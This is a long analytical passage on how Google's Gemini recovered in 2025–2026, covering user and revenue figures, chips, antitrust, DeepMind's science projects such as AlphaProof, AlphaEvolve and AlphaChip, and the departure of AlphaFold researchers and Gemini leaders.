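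On 28 October Google announced an even stronger model, Gemini 4 Carbon, and again gave it first to a limited group of security teams. Rijo (2026) reports in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* that Carbon ranked first on one AI index. Google can therefore match its rivals' best models again, though it has not yet shown that it can stay ahead of them.

### Counting users

Google reports monthly users of the Gemini app, while OpenAI reports weekly users of ChatGPT. A monthly count is larger because it includes people who rarely open the app. Suppose 600 million people use a chatbot every week and another 400 million use it once a month. The company can report a billion monthly users, but only about 93 million of the occasional users will use it in a typical week, so its weekly count will be about 693 million.

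| Approximate date | Gemini app, monthly users | ChatGPT, weekly users |
|---|---|---|
| February–March 2025 | 350 million | 400 million |
| October 2025 | 650 million | 800 million |
| February 2026 | Over 750 million | 900 million |
| July 2026 | 950 million | 1 billion |
| October–November 2026 | Over 1 billion | 1.2 billion |

The Gemini figures come from Rijo and from 9to5Google's *Gemini app hits 650+ million monthly users as Google/YouTube reports 300M subscribers* (2025), which also reports that the app had 90 million users in October 2024. The ChatGPT figures come from The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* and the research firm Sacra.

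ChatGPT's weekly count is higher than Gemini's monthly count, so its lead must be larger than the 20% in the last row. Gemini's monthly figure has stayed between 81% and 95% of ChatGPT's weekly figure since early 2025. Google did most of its catching up before then and has roughly kept pace since.

None of these figures is exact. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that people with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once. Gemini's total could have the same problem. TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026) gives an outside estimate of a billion monthly users in June 2026, but only for the ChatGPT app.

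Market share looks better for Google. Comscore, which measures audiences, estimated that Gemini received 30% of the requests Americans sent to seven AI assistants in June 2026, up from 17% in January. ChatGPT's share fell from 70% to 50%. Comscore did not publish its sample size or a margin of error, and its figures cover only the United States. Still, sampling error is unlikely to explain a shift that large. The shift may mean Gemini's American users are using it more often, which a count of monthly users would miss.

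### Counting money

Google does not publish revenue or subscriber numbers for the Gemini app. Google had 300 million paid subscriptions in October 2025, but these included YouTube and online storage. OpenAI said in December 2026 that more than 100 million people paid for ChatGPT, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. Nobody outside Google can tell how close Gemini is to that number.

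Google's clearest financial success is its cloud business. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) puts cloud revenue at $30.7 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up 103% from a year earlier. Operating profit tripled to $11.1 billion. The backlog of services that customers had signed up for but not yet received was $240 billion at the end of 2025, according to Business Chief's *How CEO Sundar Pichai Is Strengthening Google Around AI*, and had grown to $514 billion by July.

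Only part of that revenue comes from Gemini. Google Cloud also rents out chips and storage, including to companies that compete with Gemini. In October 2025 Anthropic announced that it would use up to a million of Google's TPUs. Google can therefore make money from AI even when a customer prefers Anthropic's Claude.

A rough calculation suggests that per-token charges might make up only a small part of Google's cloud revenue. In the third quarter, Google's models were processing nearly 32 billion tokens a minute for developers and businesses, or about 17 quadrillion a year. If customers paid an average of 50 cents per million tokens, a figure invented for this example, they would spend about $8.4 billion a year, or 7% of the cloud division's annual revenue at its current rate. Businesses also pay for Gemini in other ways, such as through Gemini Enterprise, which Pichai says nearly 90% of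 America's 100 largest companies use.

Search is still the larger business, with $63.4 billion in the same quarter, but its growth slowed from 19% at the start of the year to 12%. Alphabet's shares fell by more than 11% after the results. *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that one investor, David Wagner, cited fears of "AI cannibalizing the franchise". The replacement effect that may have delayed Google's chatbot in 2021 is still present, although one slow quarter does not prove that chatbots are taking searches away.

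### Chips, data centres and cash

Google started using its own TPUs in 2015 and trains Gemini on them. Designing its own chips lets it avoid paying some of the profit that a supplier such as Nvidia would charge. If a chip costs $10,000 to make and a supplier sells it for $30,000, a company that needs 100,000 of them can save up to $2 billion, minus the cost of designing its own. Google also does not have to wait behind Nvidia's other customers.

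The savings have not made Google's best model the cheapest. Artificial Analysis found that Argon cost $1.99 per task at a 50% promotional discount, compared with $3.26 for GPT-6 Astra. At full price, Argon would cost $3.98. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored only one point lower on the Intelligence Index and cost about 74 cents. Prices are an imperfect guide to costs, since a company can choose to sell at a loss. But Argon also produced more than twice as many tokens per task as Astra, which would offset some of the savings from cheaper chips.

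Google's advantage is easier to see in its cheap models and in search. Pichai said in July that AI Mode, a conversational version of Google Search, had reached its lowest cost per response since launch. It also had more than a billion monthly users.

Search profits paid for much of Google's recovery. Pichai (2026) reported in *Q4 earnings call* that Alphabet's revenue passed $400 billion in 2025. The company could afford to keep investing after Bard's failure and the embarrassments of 2024. It could also afford to buy talent, and brought back Noam Shazeer in a 2024 deal that reportedly cost $2.7 billion.

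By 2026 even those profits did not cover Alphabet's spending. The company expected to spend $200 billion that year on data centres and other long-term assets, about half of its 2025 revenue, and $300 billion in 2027. In the third quarter of 2026 it spent $9.1 billion more cash than it brought in. It had raised $84.8 billion in June by selling shares, so it now depended partly on investors, as OpenAI did. A company filing also listed $1.08 trillion of commitments, some stretching past 2031 (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*).

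Google probably needed its chips and cash to recover, because no company can train models like these without enormous computing power. But they do not explain when it recovered, since Google also had both in 2022, when it was late, and in the summer of 2026, when it fell behind again.

### Distribution and the antitrust ruling

Google can put Gemini in front of billions of people through Android phones, the Chrome browser and its search engine. In 2025 it came close to losing Chrome. Judge Amit Mehta had ruled in August 2024 that Google illegally maintained a monopoly in search, and the Justice Department asked him to make the company sell the browser.

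In September 2025, Mehta refused to make Google sell Chrome or Android. He banned exclusive contracts for distributing Google Search, Chrome, Google Assistant and the Gemini app, and ordered Google to share some search data with competitors, but he let it keep paying other companies to feature its products. One reason for his restraint was that chatbots had begun to compete with search, so ChatGPT's success helped Google keep the products it now uses to promote Gemini.

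Distribution did little for Google while its chatbot was poor. Almost two years after ChatGPT appeared, Gemini had only 90 million monthly users, even though Android was on billions of phones. Growth came after the models improved and Google released Nano Banana, an image-editing model that went viral in August 2025. Google credited Nano Banana with bringing in 23 million new users. That is a small part of the 300 million that Gemini gained between March and October of that year, though some people who came for the images probably told their friends about Gemini.

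Google gained customers in 2026 even during the months when it had no new top model and its best model was falling behind. Between February and July, Gemini's monthly users rose from about 750 million to 950 million. The number of tokens its models processed for developers and businesses more than doubled between the end of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. Some of this growth must have come from the good reception of Gemini 3 in November. Still, it suggests that once a model is good enough, most users care more about price and convenience than about having the best model, as Teece's theory would predict for a maturing product.

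In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that Gemini would be the basis for Apple's next AI models, including those behind a new version of Siri. The deal gave Gemini another route to users and is reportedly worth about $1 billion, which would be around 0.25% of Alphabet's 2025 revenue. It matters mainly as evidence of Gemini's quality, because Apple had already connected Siri to ChatGPT and had other suppliers to choose from. Gemini was already competitive by then, so the deal was more a result of Google's recovery than a cause.

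### What Google would have had without AlphaFold

| Possible cause | Did Google have it before AlphaFold 2? | Could AlphaFold have contributed? |
|---|---|---|
| Cash from search | Yes | No |
| Its own chips and data centres | Yes | No |
| Android, Chrome and search | Yes | No |
| A single AI laboratory | No, but it already owned both halves | Perhaps, by strengthening Hassabis's position |
| The Apple deal | No | Only by making Gemini better |
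| Research strength | Yes, including the Transformer | Yes |

Google would still have had the money, the chips and the users if it had never worked on proteins. OpenAI and Anthropic both built models as good as Google's without anything like AlphaFold.

AlphaFold's contribution to Google's research strength is harder to judge. Google needed that strength to get from Bard to Gemini 2.5 in two years, and money alone does not guarantee such progress. But Google Brain was already strong in research before the merger, and DeepMind had already built the language model Chinchilla and the chatbot Sparrow. AlphaFold could have added to this strength only if methods, tools or experienced people moved from the protein work into Gemini.

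## What passed from the science projects into Google's language models

AlphaFold's architecture drew on language research but contributed little to it. AlphaFold 2 used attention, which machine translation researchers had introduced six years earlier, in 2014. Google has never described a part of Gemini that came from AlphaFold, though it publishes so little about Gemini's design that a small borrowing could have gone unnoticed.

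DeepMind's other projects were more relevant to language models than AlphaFold was. Its game-playing programs, AlphaGo and AlphaZero, combined search with reinforcement learning, and both techniques can help a language model reason through a hard problem.

### Search, from Go to mathematics

Hassabis often groups AlphaGo with AlphaFold. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that in both cases DeepMind built a model of a huge space of possibilities that "guided the search in a smart way". This describes AlphaGo exactly but AlphaFold only loosely, because AlphaFold 2 refines one structure over a few passes rather than comparing thousands of candidates.

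AlphaGo looks at a board and estimates which moves are plausible and who is likely to win. It then explores possible continuations, spending most of its time on the promising ones. AlphaZero, its successor, chooses which move to explore next by giving each one a score:

$$\text{score}(a) = Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + n(a)}$$

*Q*(*a*) is the average result so far after move *a*, and *P*(*a*) is the probability the neural network assigns to that move. *N* is the number of times the search has visited this position, *n*(*a*) is the number of times it has tried the move, and *c* is a constant.

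For example, let *c* be 1 and *N* be 100. Move A has an average result of 0.5 and a probability of 0.6, and the search has tried it 80 times, so it scores 0.57. Move B has an average of 0.4 and a probability of 0.3, but the search has tried it nine times, so it scores 0.70. The program explores B next, in case it is better than it looks. It then trains the network on the moves that the search favored, which improves the next search.

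AlphaProof, which DeepMind announced in July 2024, applies this method to mathematics. Proof steps replace moves, and Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, replaces the rules. There is no opponent, so the program earns its reward by completing a proof.

Few people write proofs in Lean, so AlphaProof needed more problems to practise on. DeepMind trained a version of Gemini to translate about a million ordinary maths problems into some 80 million formal statements, according to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026). AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove them and learned from each success. When it got stuck on a contest problem, it generated variations and trained on those until it found a full solution.

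AlphaGeometry, a separate system, combines a language model with a conventional program that derives every fact it can from a diagram. The program can't add anything to the diagram, but many geometry proofs require an extra point. According to *AI for Mathematics* (2026), the language model suggests a point, the program works out what follows, and the two repeat these steps until the proof is complete.

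How much the language model contributed is debatable. The original AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 Olympiad problems. *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) reports solving 21 of them by combining older methods that use no neural network.

Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, reported that AlphaGeometry2 solved 84% of the International Mathematical Olympiad's geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, up from 54% for the first version. They replaced the old language model with one that used Gemini's architecture, rewrote the conventional program to run about 340 times as fast, and let several searches share their results. Google's language research on Gemini therefore contributed to the science project's improvement.

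At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. AlphaProof solved the hardest problem, which only five of the 609 human contestants managed. But Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) acknowledges that people first had to translate the problems into formal language, and that some solutions took up to three days, compared with the nine hours contestants get in total.

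### Deep Think drops the formal language

A year later, an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini spends longer on hard problems, solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, enough for a gold medal. It read the official questions and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, and it finished within the contest's time limit, according to Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*.

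| | AlphaZero | AlphaProof | AlphaGeometry 2 | Gemini Deep Think, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the problem | Board position | Lean | Geometry language | Ordinary language |
| How it explores | Tree search over moves | Tree search over proof steps | Several linked tree searches | Several lines of reasoning at once |
| What checks the answer | Rules of the game | Lean | Conventional geometry program | No formal checker |
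| Trained with reinforcement learning? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Deep Think kept reinforcement learning and the idea of exploring several approaches. It dropped the translation into Lean, so its finished proofs were no longer guaranteed to be correct, and human graders had to read its contest answers. The change made the method far more useful in a general product, because most people's questions can't be translated into Lean.

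In his conversation with Manyika, Hassabis said that Deep Think converts a problem into formal language and works on the proof until it is verifiably correct. That matches how AlphaProof works, but it contradicts the account by Luong and Lockhart, who led the 2025 project and are the better source.

The evidence that Deep Think owed its success to AlphaProof is mixed. Luong and Lockhart mention new reinforcement learning techniques and training data from theorem proving, but they do not say that either came from AlphaProof. DeepMind had also tested a separate Gemini system that worked in ordinary language at the 2024 Olympiad, and that system looks like a closer predecessor to Deep Think.

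The credits in the two announcements show a similar mixture. All eight people whom DeepMind named as leaders or key contributors of AlphaGeometry 2 also worked on the 2025 project, but only four of the 19 named for AlphaProof did, and none of its three leaders did. Thang Luong, who led the technical work in 2025, had co-written the paper on Meena, an early Google chatbot, so the project also drew on Google Brain's language research.

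The result gave Google little lead. OpenAI had announced the same score two days earlier with an experimental model that also wrote its proofs in ordinary language, though former medallists graded them rather than Olympiad officials. Other researchers then built a system that repeatedly checks and corrects a model's proofs. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) notes that this system solved five of the six problems whether it used Gemini 2.5 Pro, xAI's Grok-4 or OpenAI's GPT-5. The paper also lists several rivals to AlphaProof, including the open-source Numina-Lean-Agent, which solved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam, a hard contest for undergraduates.

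OpenAI had also been first to sell a model trained with reinforcement learning to improve long chains of reasoning. It released o1 in September 2024, two months after AlphaProof's Olympiad result, and Google released its first comparable Gemini model that December. DeepMind had years of experience with reinforcement learning, but it had published the main ideas, and OpenAI had its own specialists. Researchers from the two companies had developed an early form of reinforcement learning from human feedback together in 2017.

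In August 2025, Google released a faster but weaker version of its Olympiad model, Deep Think, to subscribers to its most expensive plan. This version performed at bronze-medal level. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, which Google paid for, found it good at using background knowledge and doing precise calculations, but short on creativity.

### AlphaEvolve and the cost of training Gemini

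AlphaEvolve provides the clearest measured benefit to Gemini from DeepMind's scientific work. The program uses Gemini to improve other programs and grew out of FunSearch, a 2023 DeepMind system for finding new results in mathematics. FunSearch's lead author, Bernardino Romera-Paredes, had also worked on AlphaFold 2.

To use AlphaEvolve, someone writes a description of the problem, a starting program that may be very crude, and an evaluator, which is code that scores any solution. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the loop that follows:

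- Choose: the system picks some earlier programs from its database and puts them in a prompt, along with their scores.
- Propose: Gemini suggests changes to the code. A small, fast model supplies many ideas, and a larger one supplies fewer but better ones.
- Test: the evaluator runs each new program and scores it. Weak candidates fail on easy tests before they use up much computing power.
- Select: the database keeps high-scoring programs, but also some unusual ones that might lead somewhere later.

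Language models often make things up, but here a bad suggestion gets a low score. When Novikov and colleagues removed the evolutionary part and gave Gemini the same starting program every time, the results were much worse.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method of this kind, which dated from 1969. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known answer about 75% of the time and beat it about 20% of the time.

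Its largest saving came from Google's data centres. A server can run out of memory while it still has processor time to spare, which leaves that processor time stranded. AlphaEvolve wrote a short formula that ranks the servers available for a new job:

$$\text{score} = -\left(p + m + \frac{m}{p} + \frac{p}{m}\right)$$

Here *p* is the fraction of the server's free processor capacity that the job would take, and *m* is the fraction of its free memory. A job that would take half of each gives the server a score of −3, while one that would take 20% of the processor capacity and 80% of the memory gives it −5.25. Google's scheduler gives priority to servers with higher scores, so it favours those where the job would use up both resources evenly. Measurements by Google after it introduced the formula showed that it recovered an average of 0.7% of the computing resources across its fleet.

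Novikov and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve to speed up a kernel, a small program that runs constantly during training. The kernel multiplies large matrices by cutting them into tiles, and the best tile size depends on details of the chip. AlphaEvolve's rule for choosing the size made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. A 23% speed-up shortens a task by about 19%, so the two figures are consistent if the kernel took up about a twentieth of the training time.

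Stanford University's AI Index estimated that the computing power for training Gemini Ultra, Google's largest model of 2023, cost $191 million. A 1% saving on that run would be worth:

$191 million × 0.01 ≈ $1.9 million

A 1% saving on a hypothetical $1 billion training run would be worth $10 million, or 0.005% of the $200 billion that Alphabet expected to invest in 2026. Google could instead spend the saving on more training, but according to the formula from DeepMind's Chinchilla study, 1% more computing power reduces a model's avoidable error by only about 0.15%.

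The 0.7% is probably worth more, because it applies all year and to far more machines. If the servers it covers cost a hypothetical $50 billion, the recovered capacity would have cost $350 million to buy. But the formula deals with ordinary processors and memory, and the benefit is spread across everything Google runs, so only part of it helps Gemini.

AlphaEvolve also cut the time Google's engineers needed to tune the kernel to days. Tuning it by hand took several months according to the white paper, or weeks according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025). The time saved may matter more than the 1%, because the engineers can use it to improve something else.

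In another early result, AlphaEvolve removed some unnecessary bits from a circuit in an upcoming TPU, but Google's ordinary design software independently found the same improvement. Novikov and colleagues themselves called the gains so far "moderate".

AlphaEvolve has since become a regular tool for TPU design, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026). In two days, it found better rules for deciding what a chip should keep in its fast memory, work that had previously taken people months. It also cut by 20% the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage.

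The method works only when a computer can score the answer, and writing a good scoring program can be hard. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering constraints they had not thought to state and finding rewards that led it to valid solutions.

Competitors can copy AlphaEvolve's method fairly easily. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) names three open-source systems that followed it. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes a fourth, which matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. But the improved kernels and scheduling rules stay inside Google, and a rule written for TPUs would be of little use on Nvidia's chips. Google can therefore keep these savings to itself, which it could never do with AlphaFold 2's predictions, but OpenAI can look for similar savings on its own machines.

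Google also sells AlphaEvolve, which Google Cloud offered to selected customers in December 2025 and to all customers in July 2026. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models, and Schrödinger, which makes drug-design software, used it to make some of its simulations about four times as fast. Both results come from Google's own announcement, and Google had no reason to mention customers who gained nothing. Google has not published what it earns from selling AlphaEvolve.

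### AlphaChip and the dispute over its results

AlphaChip also uses reinforcement learning to improve Google's hardware. Google Brain, rather than DeepMind, developed the method and published it in *Nature* in 2021. Google started calling it AlphaChip in 2024, after the two labs had merged.

The system arranges the large components of a chip, such as blocks of memory, before other software fills in the rest. It treats this as a game, placing one component at a time on a grid. It gets a higher reward at the end when the wires are short and not too crowded. Google first trains it on earlier chip designs, so it starts each new one with some experience. The 2021 paper reported that it could produce layouts in under six hours that matched or beat those of human engineers.

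Google has used AlphaChip's layouts in several generations of TPU. AlphaChip laid out 25 blocks of Trillium, a TPU announced in 2024, with wires on average 6.2% shorter than in human experts' layouts. Shorter wires can reduce power use and delays, but Google has not said how much faster or cheaper they made the whole chip.

Critics questioned whether reinforcement learning was responsible for the improvement. A group at the University of California, San Diego, led by Andrew Kahng, tried to reproduce the method and reported in 2023 that simulated annealing often did better. Simulated annealing is a decades-old technique that makes random changes to a layout and accepts fewer harmful ones over time. Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher, published a longer critique in which he also accused the original paper of leaving out important details.

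AlphaChip's creators, Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, and Google's Jeff Dean replied that the San Diego group had skipped the training on earlier designs and used far less computing power. The first objection is serious, because learning from earlier chips was central to the paper's claim. The three also pointed out that Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software. *Nature* investigated the paper and let it stand, with an addendum giving more detail.

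Google's repeated use of AlphaChip is good evidence that its engineers find it useful, since a bad layout would be expensive, but weaker evidence that it beats every alternative. Google says AlphaChip won an internal blind comparison with two commercial programs. It has released neither the layouts nor the designs used to train AlphaChip, so outsiders can't repeat the test that would settle the matter. Even if the critics are right, Google may still be getting good layouts, but by a complicated method.

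### The strike team

DeepMind may also have passed on a way of working. Mallaby says that Hassabis brought the idea of the strike team from the video game industry, where he worked before founding DeepMind. Researchers normally follow their own ideas, but once a problem looks solvable, managers stop that work and move everyone onto a single codebase with one defined goal.

According to TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026), a summary of an interview with Mallaby, DeepMind used strike teams for AlphaGo and AlphaFold, and Google Brain had nothing like them. Many people expected the 2023 merger of the two labs to fail. Mallaby says it succeeded largely because Hassabis used the strike team to build Gemini, which within two and a half years was outscoring OpenAI's models on benchmarks.

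The story is plausible and fits David Luan's account of how hard it was to concentrate computing power at Google Brain. AlphaFold would also have given Hassabis and his managers practice at running such a project, and a success to point to when they asked researchers to give up their own projects.

But it rests mainly on Mallaby's account, and nobody has measured the effect. The merger also gave Gemini more researchers and more chips, so results would likely have improved under almost any sensible management. Google still had the same structure when it fell behind again in 2026. OpenAI had concentrated on a few large projects for years without drawing on protein research, so the strike team may have only helped Google catch up. DeepMind had already used the practice for AlphaGo, so it did not originate with AlphaFold.

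### General models take over specialised work

Since about 2024, Gemini has contributed more to the science projects than it has gained from them. AlphaProof needed Gemini to translate its practice problems, and AlphaGeometry 2 needed it to suggest points to add to diagrams. AlphaEvolve, which also uses Gemini, replaced a specialised system. DeepMind had built AlphaTensor, a relative of AlphaZero, in 2022 purely to find faster ways of multiplying matrices. AlphaEvolve produced better methods than AlphaTensor, although it also does many other jobs. Google also chose a scheduling formula from AlphaEvolve over a system trained with deep reinforcement learning, because the formula performed better and engineers could read and fix it.

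Scientific tools built on language models now improve when the models do. FunSearch did not benefit from larger models, but Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve improved as the model behind it did. Money that Google spends on Gemini for commercial reasons therefore also helps its scientists.

Google's AI co-scientist, announced in February 2025, proposes hypotheses, which is a less well-defined task. A researcher describes a goal in ordinary language, and several copies of Gemini take different roles. Some search the literature and suggest ideas, and others criticise them. The ideas then compete in a tournament with Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players, and the best ones go back for revision. The tournament resembles AlphaZero's games against itself, but a language model picks the winners, which is much less reliable than using the rules of chess or the score from AlphaEvolve's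 evaluator.

In the co-scientist's best-known test, José Penadés of Imperial College London asked it how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. His team had worked on the question for about ten years and had not yet published its answer. Within two days, the co-scientist ranked the same answer first, which was that the DNA spreads by using tails from different viruses. The result was impressive, but the team had published an important part of the explanation in 2023, and the system had access to that paper.

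Researchers now also use general models for formal mathematics. In *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (2026), Gemini Deep Think wrote a proof of a result in mathematical physics, and Anthropic's Claude Code turned it into about 10,000 lines of Lean. One mathematician supervised the work over ten days and said that Gemini was not very useful after the first proof. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (2026) collects more cases from computer science, economics and physics. In one, Deep Think overcame an obstacle in computational geometry by finding a relevant theorem in a distant area of mathematics.

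Protein structure prediction has mostly stayed with specialised systems, but a general model can run AlphaFold as a tool and interpret the result, as the co-scientist can. That could make Gemini more useful to a biologist, though it gives Google little advantage over OpenAI or Anthropic, whose models can run the same free AlphaFold 2 code.

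## Where the AlphaFold researchers went

DeepMind published most of what it learned from AlphaFold, but only the people who built the system knew the rest. Google could use that unpublished knowledge in Gemini only if those people stayed and worked on language models. By the summer of 2026 the team had dispersed, and its leader had left for Anthropic.

### How the team broke up

The Financial Times reported the break-up on 29 July 2026, after analysing job moves and speaking to people familiar with them, according to PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*. The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic* summarises what the newspaper found:

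- Most of the original authors of the AlphaFold papers had moved to other work inside DeepMind over the past year. Their new projects involved Gemini, enzyme design, nuclear fusion and genomics.
- Others had transferred to Isomorphic Labs.
- Nearly a quarter of the papers' full-time DeepMind authors had left the company.

DeepMind confirmed the moves, but a spokesperson said many had happened more than a year earlier, as Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed* reports. Both accounts can be right, since "most" and "many" are imprecise. Anyone who changed projects before August 2025 did so when Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the best models available, so Google's coding troubles in 2026 cannot have been the reason.

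AlphaFold's public database and prediction server remain available.

Nearly a quarter of the authors had left, but the AlphaFold 2 paper was five years old by then. If they had left at a steady rate since its publication, about 5.6% of those remaining would have gone each year (0.944⁵ ≈ 0.75). That is modest for an industry in which rivals compete so hard for researchers. The rate would be higher for authors who appear only on the 2024 AlphaFold 3 paper, because they had less time to leave. An average rate also doesn't account for who left, and several of the people who went to Anthropic had been central to the work.

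### John Jumper's move to Anthropic

Jumper joined DeepMind in 2017. When he announced his departure, he wrote that Hassabis "took a real chance" by letting him lead AlphaFold six months after he finished his PhD (PYMNTS, *Google's Nobel-Winning AI Expert Departing for Anthropic*, 2026).

John Jumper, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, started his last job at Google in early 2026, when he and Jonas Adler, another AlphaFold researcher, moved to a team called Code Strike. Google had formed the team to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI in AI coding, which was the weakest part of Google's main commercial model. This is the clearest known case of Google using AlphaFold researchers to compete in frontier AI.

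He was there for six months at most. On 19 June 2026 he said he was leaving for Anthropic, one of the two companies Code Strike was supposed to catch up with. Gemini's coding improved sharply with Gemini 4 Argon in September. Jumper and Adler may have contributed, but Google has not said who was responsible, and many other people were working on the same problem.

Adler and a third AlphaFold researcher, Alexander Pritzel, also went to Anthropic. The Decoder and The Next Web's *DeepMind won a Nobel for AlphaFold. Then it broke up the team* name them, following the Financial Times. Adler is the second-listed author of the AlphaFold 3 paper, and Pritzel is the third-listed author of the AlphaFold 2 paper. A DeepMind employee told the Financial Times that all three men had been "instrumental, important, core members" of the company.

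Anthropic did not immediately explain what Jumper would do there (Singh, 2026, *US scientist John Jumper to leave Google DeepMind for Anthropic*), but biology is the obvious guess. The company was interested in science before Jumper's move. It had announced partnerships with the Allen Institute and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute in February (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute*), and it launched Claude Science, a product for biology and drug discovery, the same year. Jumper's reputation should still help Anthropic with biologists.

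He could also help with Anthropic's coding work. He isn't allowed to take Google's code or confidential data with him, but he still knows which kinds of approach tend to fail. Papers rarely include that knowledge, and it can save a competitor months.

### Noam Shazeer's second departure

Two days before Jumper's announcement, Noam Shazeer said he was leaving Google for OpenAI. Shazeer, a co-inventor of the Transformer, had also left Google in 2021. Neowin's *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer is leaving for OpenAI* (2026) reports that Google brought him back in 2024 through a deal with his start-up, Character.AI, and that several of his researchers returned with him. He became a vice president of engineering and one of the leaders of Gemini.

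The deal reportedly cost $2.7 billion, but Shazeer left less than two years later, according to Reuters' *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO-bound OpenAI* (2026). That is more than $120 million for each of the roughly 22 months he stayed. This figure overstates what Google paid for him, because the money also covered the other researchers and a licence to the start-up's technology. Google did get something in return, since Gemini went from trailing its rivals to leading them during those months, before falling behind again.

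*Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) discusses Jumper's departure alongside Shazeer's. Jumper had scientific prestige and Shazeer had money, but both left, so it is hard to believe that either is enough to keep people.

Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Reuters that OpenAI and Anthropic can offer researchers less bureaucracy and a more focused effort to build superintelligence. OpenAI was also preparing to go public, and employees who hold shares before a listing can make a lot of money. Several Google employees said publicly that they had resigned over an April agreement that lets the American military use the company's technology, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). There is no public evidence that Jumper or Shazeer left for that reason.

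### The changes of August 2026

On 5 August, a week after the Financial Times report, Google announced that Hassabis was giving up running DeepMind to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, while continuing to lead Isomorphic Labs. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the laboratory's chief technology officer, took over. In a memo published in Pichai and Hassabis's *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai told staff that Hassabis had been spending much of his time on work outside the company and would now concentrate on shaping the future of artificial general intelligence.

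Kavukcuoglu is a senior vice president who reports to Pichai, and he did not inherit the title of chief executive. Some DeepMind employees told Axios that they saw this as a further loss of independence for the lab. Senior executives at Google Cloud, who sell Gemini to businesses, welcomed the appointment. Cyprus Mail's *Google AI shake up puts Greek Cypriot Hassabis in top science role* (2026), citing Reuters, says that Kavukcuoglu had worked with them more closely than Hassabis had.

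The Information reported that Kavukcuoglu had already been running DeepMind from day to day. His promotion to Google's chief AI architect in 2025 supports this, since he then began reporting to Pichai as well as Hassabis and agreed to move from London to California, according to Reuters. The August announcement therefore probably changed who had the title more than who made the decisions.

The same day, Jeff Dean left Google after 27 years to found Discovery Loop, a company that aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. Three colleagues left with him: Sanjay Ghemawat, who had built much of Google's computing infrastructure with Dean; Quoc Le, a co-founder of Google Brain; and Oriol Vinyals, a DeepMind vice president. Google said the timing was a coincidence and that Dean's exit was unrelated to Hassabis's new role.

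| Person | Main role at Google | AlphaFold 2 author? | What he did in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Jumper | Led AlphaFold | Yes | Left for Anthropic |
| Jonas Adler | AlphaFold researcher | Yes | Left for Anthropic |
| Alexander Pritzel | AlphaFold researcher | Yes | Left for Anthropic |
| Noam Shazeer | Co-led Gemini | No | Left for OpenAI |
| Jeff Dean | Co-led Gemini | No | Founded Discovery Loop |
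| Oriol Vinyals | Co-led Gemini | Yes | Founded Discovery Loop |
| Sanjay Ghemawat | Computing infrastructure | No | Founded Discovery Loop |
| Quoc Le | Language and vision research | No | Founded Discovery Loop |
| Demis Hassabis | Ran DeepMind | Yes | Became chair |
| Koray Kavukcuoglu | Chief technology officer | Yes | Took over DeepMind |

Shazeer, Dean and Vinyals had led Gemini together, and all three announced their departures within seven weeks. Their departures weakened Google's position in frontier AI more than the loss of the AlphaFold team did. They also show that Google's trouble keeping people was not limited to its scientists. The Information's sources said Dean had become less central to Gemini by then, so the loss may be smaller than it appears.

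Google kept a connection to Discovery Loop. Wilson Sonsini (2026), the start-up's law firm, lists Alphabet among the investors in a first funding round led by Radical Ventures and Khosla Ventures. Google will also rent computing power to the start-up and work with it on machine-learning software. If Discovery Loop succeeds, Alphabet's stake will rise in value and Google Cloud will gain a large customer.

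Google gave up control over what the four work on. Discovery Loop is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) quotes Dean telling the New York Times that the company might make decisions that were not purely in its financial interest. DeepMind's founders had once tried to negotiate similar independence from inside Google.

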